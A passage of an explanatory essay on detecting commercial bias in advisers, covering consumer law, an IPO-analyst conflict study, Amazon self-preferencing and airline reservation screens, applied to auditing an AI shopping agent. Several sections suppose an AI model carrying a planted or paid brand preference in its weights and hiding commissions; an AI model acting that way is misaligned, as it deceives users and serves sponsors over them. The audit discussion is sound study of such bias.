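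The European Union has a more specific rule. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, makes it unfair in all circumstances to provide search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. Courts and authorities can order a company to stop without proof of intent, negligence or actual loss, although consumers who want compensation must still show damage. The directive defines ranking broadly, whatever the technology, but courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's single recommendation counts as a search result.

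A flight assistant that earns commission and hides it could therefore break both US and EU rules, even if every flight it recommended was a reasonable choice. The EU's ranking rule applies only when a payment is involved, so it doesn't cover a natural brand preference. It may not cover a model that favours its maker's products either, though the general rules against misleading consumers could still apply.

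An auditor's statistics could justify investigating whether an assistant has a planted brand preference, but proof that a sponsor paid for it would probably be in contracts and invoices, which the Federal Trade Commission can compel a company to produce.

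## Stock analysts, airline screens and Amazon's own brands

People suspected advisers of commercial bias long before language models existed, but investigators seldom had a contract or invoice that would settle the matter. Some researchers checked how the shares recommended by stock analysts performed. Others compared Amazon's own brands with similar products in the same search results. Airline regulators restricted which factors could affect a flight's ranking, so they didn't have to prove why each biased ranking occurred.

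### How the recommended shares performed

An investment bank that underwrites a company's initial public offering (IPO) earns a fee for selling the company's shares to the public for the first time. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested whether these analysts gave worse advice about their bank's own clients. For 391 IPOs from 1990 and 1991, they found 214 "buy" recommendations made in the first year after each offering. The table shows average returns relative to companies of similar size.

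| | Recommended by the underwriter's analyst | Recommended by another bank's analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

This is an outcome test. An analyst who holds clients and non-clients to the same standard should do about equally well with both, so a worse result for clients suggests a lower standard for them. The researcher doesn't have to judge how good each company looked at the time.

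The test also counts against the most obvious innocent explanation, which is that an underwriter's analysts might know more than their competitors because the bank examines a company closely before selling its shares. If so, their recommendations should have done better, but they did 18.4 percentage points worse. The underwriters weren't just bad at choosing shares either, because at 12 of the 14 banks that Michaely and Womack compared, recommendations of non-clients did better than recommendations of clients. If the two kinds were equally good, at least 12 of 14 banks would show that pattern less than 1% of the time.

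The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 34 points. Share prices vary so much that detecting a gap of five points would take roughly 2,200 recommendations of each kind.

For a shopping agent, the equivalent of a share's later return is whether the buyer sends the shoes back, complains or is still happy with them after six months. The model's weights don't contain this information. Suppose buyers return 20% of the other shoes the agent recommends and 25% of brand X's. Telling these rates apart would take about 1,090 purchases from each group, or more than 700 years for an owner who buys three pairs a year. The owner would have to pool records with thousands of other people who use the same model, or get records from a retailer.

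Shares are also easier to study than shoes because their prices are public even when nobody recommends them. Michaely and Womack could compare all the companies in their sample over the first year after the IPO. Those that only the underwriter recommended returned −0.1%, not much better than the −5.4% for companies with no recommendation. Those that only other banks recommended returned 34.4%, and those with both kinds of recommendation returned 36.1%. The underwriter's support seems to have added almost nothing. But these returns start at the IPO, before most of the recommendations, so other banks may have recommended some shares because they had already risen.

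An owner could try something similar by also putting every question to a second company's agent. If buyers are less happy with the shoes that only the first agent recommends than with those that both recommend, the first agent's extra recommendations are probably poor. The owner would again need records of what happened after the purchase.

### When averages mislead

A biased adviser may recommend the favoured brand's best products on merit and lower the standard only for borderline ones. An average over all its recommendations combines the two groups, so it can hide a real bias or suggest one that doesn't exist. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

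Suppose a shopping agent should recommend a shoe only if the buyer is at least 80% likely to keep it. The table shows how many recommendations the agent made at each level of likelihood.

| | 70% chance | 80% chance | 90% chance | Average share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other brands, standard of 80% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 85% |
| X, standard lowered to 70% | 100 | 100 | 400 | 85% |
| X, same standard of 80%, fewer excellent matches | 0 | 300 | 100 | 82.5% |

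In the second row the agent is biased, because it recommends 100 pairs of X that it would have rejected from any other brand. An outcome test doesn't detect this, since buyers keep 85% of the shoes in both groups. X suits many of these buyers so well that they would have kept 88% of its shoes under an honest standard, and the bias only lowers that to the other brands' 85%. In the third row the agent is honest, but X looks favoured because more of its shoes barely meet the standard.

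The same thing could have happened with the analysts. If a bank's own clients included more companies that were only just worth buying, recommendations of clients would have a lower average return even if analysts held every company to the same standard. Michaely and Womack still found a gap of 15.5 points after controlling for company size, industry and time since the IPO, but such controls can't show which recommendations were borderline.

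A known minimum standard would help. A "buy" recommendation implies that the stock should beat the market, so if every recommended stock were expected to do so, their average return relative to the market should be positive. The underwriters' average was −5.3%, but with 112 recommendations and returns that vary this much, it could differ from zero by chance. Shoes have no equivalent of the market return, so an auditor would have to decide what proportion of buyers ought to be satisfied.

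Here the weights can help the owner find close calls, which are questions on which the agent gives X and one rival nearly equal probabilities. When the agent draws its answer at random from those probabilities, chance decides which of the two shoes the owner buys. If buyers are less satisfied with X in these cases, the agent has been applying a lower standard to X than to the rival. The owner still needs satisfaction records from the close calls themselves, which are a small part of all purchases.

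Even this comparison would miss a tilt that affects only choices between equally good shoes, because neither choice leads to a worse outcome. It also can't distinguish a planted tilt from a natural brand preference, because both can lower the standard for X.

### Conflict of interest or honest optimism

Michaely and Womack acknowledge that their evidence doesn't decisively show whether the bias was deliberate or honest. Companies may choose the underwriter that thinks most highly of them, in which case its analysts were too optimistic from the start. Analysts may also grow attached to companies they helped bring to market and give too little weight to bad news about them. They tended to recommend clients whose shares had just fallen, which could have been a deliberate attempt to lift the price, but they could also have still believed in the original valuation.

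They also described the results to 31 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had no reason to say so if they didn't believe it. Still, this is a small survey of opinions, and the questionnaire told people that the bias was real before asking about its cause.

An internal Morgan Stanley memo gave better evidence of intent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992 that the memo's stated objective was a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". The owner of a shopping agent could study its weights for years without finding such clear evidence of intent.

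An underwriting fee is only one possible motive. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) also covers other banking services, such as advice on mergers, and companies that a bank only hoped to win as clients. Similarly, an auditor who checks an assistant's recommendations against a list of current advertisers could miss a company that hasn't bought ads yet but that the provider may want to please.

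### Amazon's brands in its search results

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and decides where they appear in its search results. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers, who installed a browser extension that recorded 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. Because Amazon can personalise its results, real shoppers' searches are better evidence than searches from a new test account.

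Farronato and colleagues then fitted a regression of this form:

position = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + γ × (other characteristics) + search effect

Position 1 is the top of the page, so a negative α means Amazon's brands appear higher. The search effect limits the comparison to products in the same search. The other characteristics include price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product's title matches the search.

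| Comparison | Advantage of Amazon's brands | Advantage of sponsored products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same search | 6.16 places | 7.09 places |
| Same search and similar characteristics | 3.84 places | 6.55 places |
| As above, only searches that returned an Amazon brand | 2.90 places | 8.32 places |

Sponsored products are a useful comparison because sellers pay for their prominence. In the versions of the test that account for other characteristics, Amazon's brands got about 30% to 60% of the advantage of a paid placement. Fame doesn't seem to explain this, since other well-known brands, such as Duracell and Heinz, appeared only 0.66 places higher than comparable products, a difference that could be due to chance.

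It is harder to rule out that Amazon's brands rank higher because of quality the study couldn't observe. Farronato and colleagues had no data on how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and they accept that these figures may justify the higher ranking. Accounting for the other characteristics they could observe removed 2.32 places of the original advantage, apparently in large part because Amazon's brands are cheap and have many reviews. If the unobserved characteristics mattered as much, the advantage would fall to about 1.5 places. Waldfogel (2024) makes the same objection to this kind of regression, and it applies equally when AI models rank their makers' products higher than benchmark results would place them.

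The estimated advantage also depends heavily on the data. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* used over 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites and estimated the advantage at 24 places, controlling only for basic product characteristics. That was large compared with the advantage of 142 other popular brands.

A later fall in the advantage is more revealing because it came shortly after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that limits how far a platform may favour its own products. Amazon's products presumably didn't get worse that month, so the sudden fall suggests that at least part of the advantage had been Amazon's choice. However, *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* (May, 2025) reports that Amazon's products began disappearing from search results in 2023, and the ones that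 remained may not have been typical.

An outcome test could avoid some of these difficulties. If Amazon ranked products only by how well it expected them to sell, its own brands and other products should sell about equally well from the same position. If Amazon had placed its own brands too high, they would sell less than the others. Comparing products in the same position also reduces the borderline problem, because the ranking gives them nearly the same score. But the test needs sales figures for each position, which Amazon holds, and Amazon might have honest reasons to rank by something other than sales, such as return rates.

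The Federal Trade Commission went further in its 2023 lawsuit, alleging that Amazon ranks its own products above ones it "knows are of better quality". The commission would need Amazon's internal assessments of the products to prove this, because a regression can't establish what Amazon knows.

The owner of a shopping agent can collect some of this evidence more easily than Amazon's critics could. To repeat the regression, the owner needs a log of every product the agent considered, with its price, rating and delivery time. The weights don't contain that log, but software on the owner's computer can record it. The owner can run a name swap instead of the regression. Whether X deserves its advantage still depends on how its shoes perform after purchase.

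### The half-hour penalty

Before the internet, most American travellers bought their air tickets from travel agents, and in 1976 airlines began supplying those agents with computer terminals. A terminal displayed the flights of many airlines, but the airline that owned the system decided their order. According to the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used American's system by 1985, and those with 27% used United's.

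The court illustrated the bias with a hypothetical case. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a penalty of 30 minutes to every rival flight:

ranking score = minutes from the requested time + penalty

| Flight | Minutes from noon | Penalty | Score | Place on the screen |
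| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United, 12:25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | First |
| Frontier, 12:00 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Second |

If United's flight left at 12:35, Frontier's would still come first. The penalty changes the order only when the rival's advantage is less than half an hour, so it works much like a planted preference that matters only when the options are close. The screen showed the true departure times, and many customers didn't care about 25 minutes. But each screen had room for only eight flights, and a busy agent might never look at the next one. The court thought the advantage seemed small but noted that it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra revenue.

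### A rule about the ranking

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, considered this bias hard to detect. Even if travel agents noticed it, the airline could change it almost at will. In March 1984 the Board therefore proposed in the Federal Register (1984) to ban systems from ranking flights by airline and to require their owners to tell the other airlines what ranking criteria they used. The Board adopted rules against bias that summer, and they took effect in November.

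The Board did not have to prove intent in each instance. It had argued from general evidence that biased screens misled travellers and weakened competition. The law let it act before anyone had broken an antitrust law if it saw a significant potential for abuse. A system's owner broke the ban if the system used an airline's identity to order flights, regardless of the owner's reason or how good the top flights were. United wanted a hearing with live witnesses and cross-examination before the Board made the rules, but it didn't get one, and the court upheld the rules in 1985.

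The ban also meant that nobody had to agree on how much the bias was worth. United's own 1983 analysis found that a travel agent who used its system instead of another airline's brought it 13% more revenue. United argued that only about half of this was extra sales, and that the new rules had ended those sales. Its competitors' consultants assumed that the rules had removed only half of the benefit. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found the evidence too thin to estimate the extra revenue. It also recorded complaints from other airlines that the screens were still biased.

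An owner who can't rank flights by airline name may still find a criterion that favours the same airline. The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, conceded in the Federal Register (1997) that they did not prohibit every unfair display. Systems could rank a connection on a single airline above one with a change of airline. Some travellers prefer to stay with one airline, but this ranking also helps large airlines, which can offer more such connections. The department proposed requiring every system to offer at least one display that didn't favour single-airline connections.

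The ban lapsed because the ownership of the systems changed. By 2004 the American airlines had sold their stakes and were selling more tickets on their own websites. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules that January and the ban on biased displays at the end of July. The department kept the ban six months longer because it thought systems might otherwise start biasing their displays at once. Selling the stakes had removed the owners' reason to favour their own flights, but a system could still sell a better position to any airline.

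A weaker rule replaced the ban in 2016 and was still in force in July 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a flight search service may rank flights by airline identity if it says so at the top of every page of results. The service must also give the most prominent place to the flights that best match what the user asked for. This rule might well cover a travel agency's AI assistant, but it doesn't cover shoe recommendations.

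### Writing the rule into a shopping agent

An inspector could look for a 30-minute penalty in a reservation system's ranking program. A language model's ranking criteria are in its weights, but not as a formula anyone can read. Nearly every model would violate a ban on any effect of brand names, because ordinary training also produces brand preferences. The ban would also discard more useful information than the airline rule did, because a flight's time and fare describe most of what a traveller needs to compare, while a shoe's listed features leave out how long it will last.

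The owner can apply the rule to part of the process instead. The agent could collect the price, weight and customer rating of each shoe, and a short separate program could then sort them by the owner's criteria without being given the shoes' names. If durability matters, the owner could add return or repair rates to the criteria, but would have to get those rates from retailers or other buyers.

A tilt could still affect which shoes the agent collects. The criteria could also favour X, much as the preference for single-airline connections favoured large airlines. Ranking by number of reviews, for example, would help any well-known brand. But the rule makes part of the audit easier. A shoe's price and weight have correct values, so the owner can check the agent's entries against the product pages without an untampered twin.
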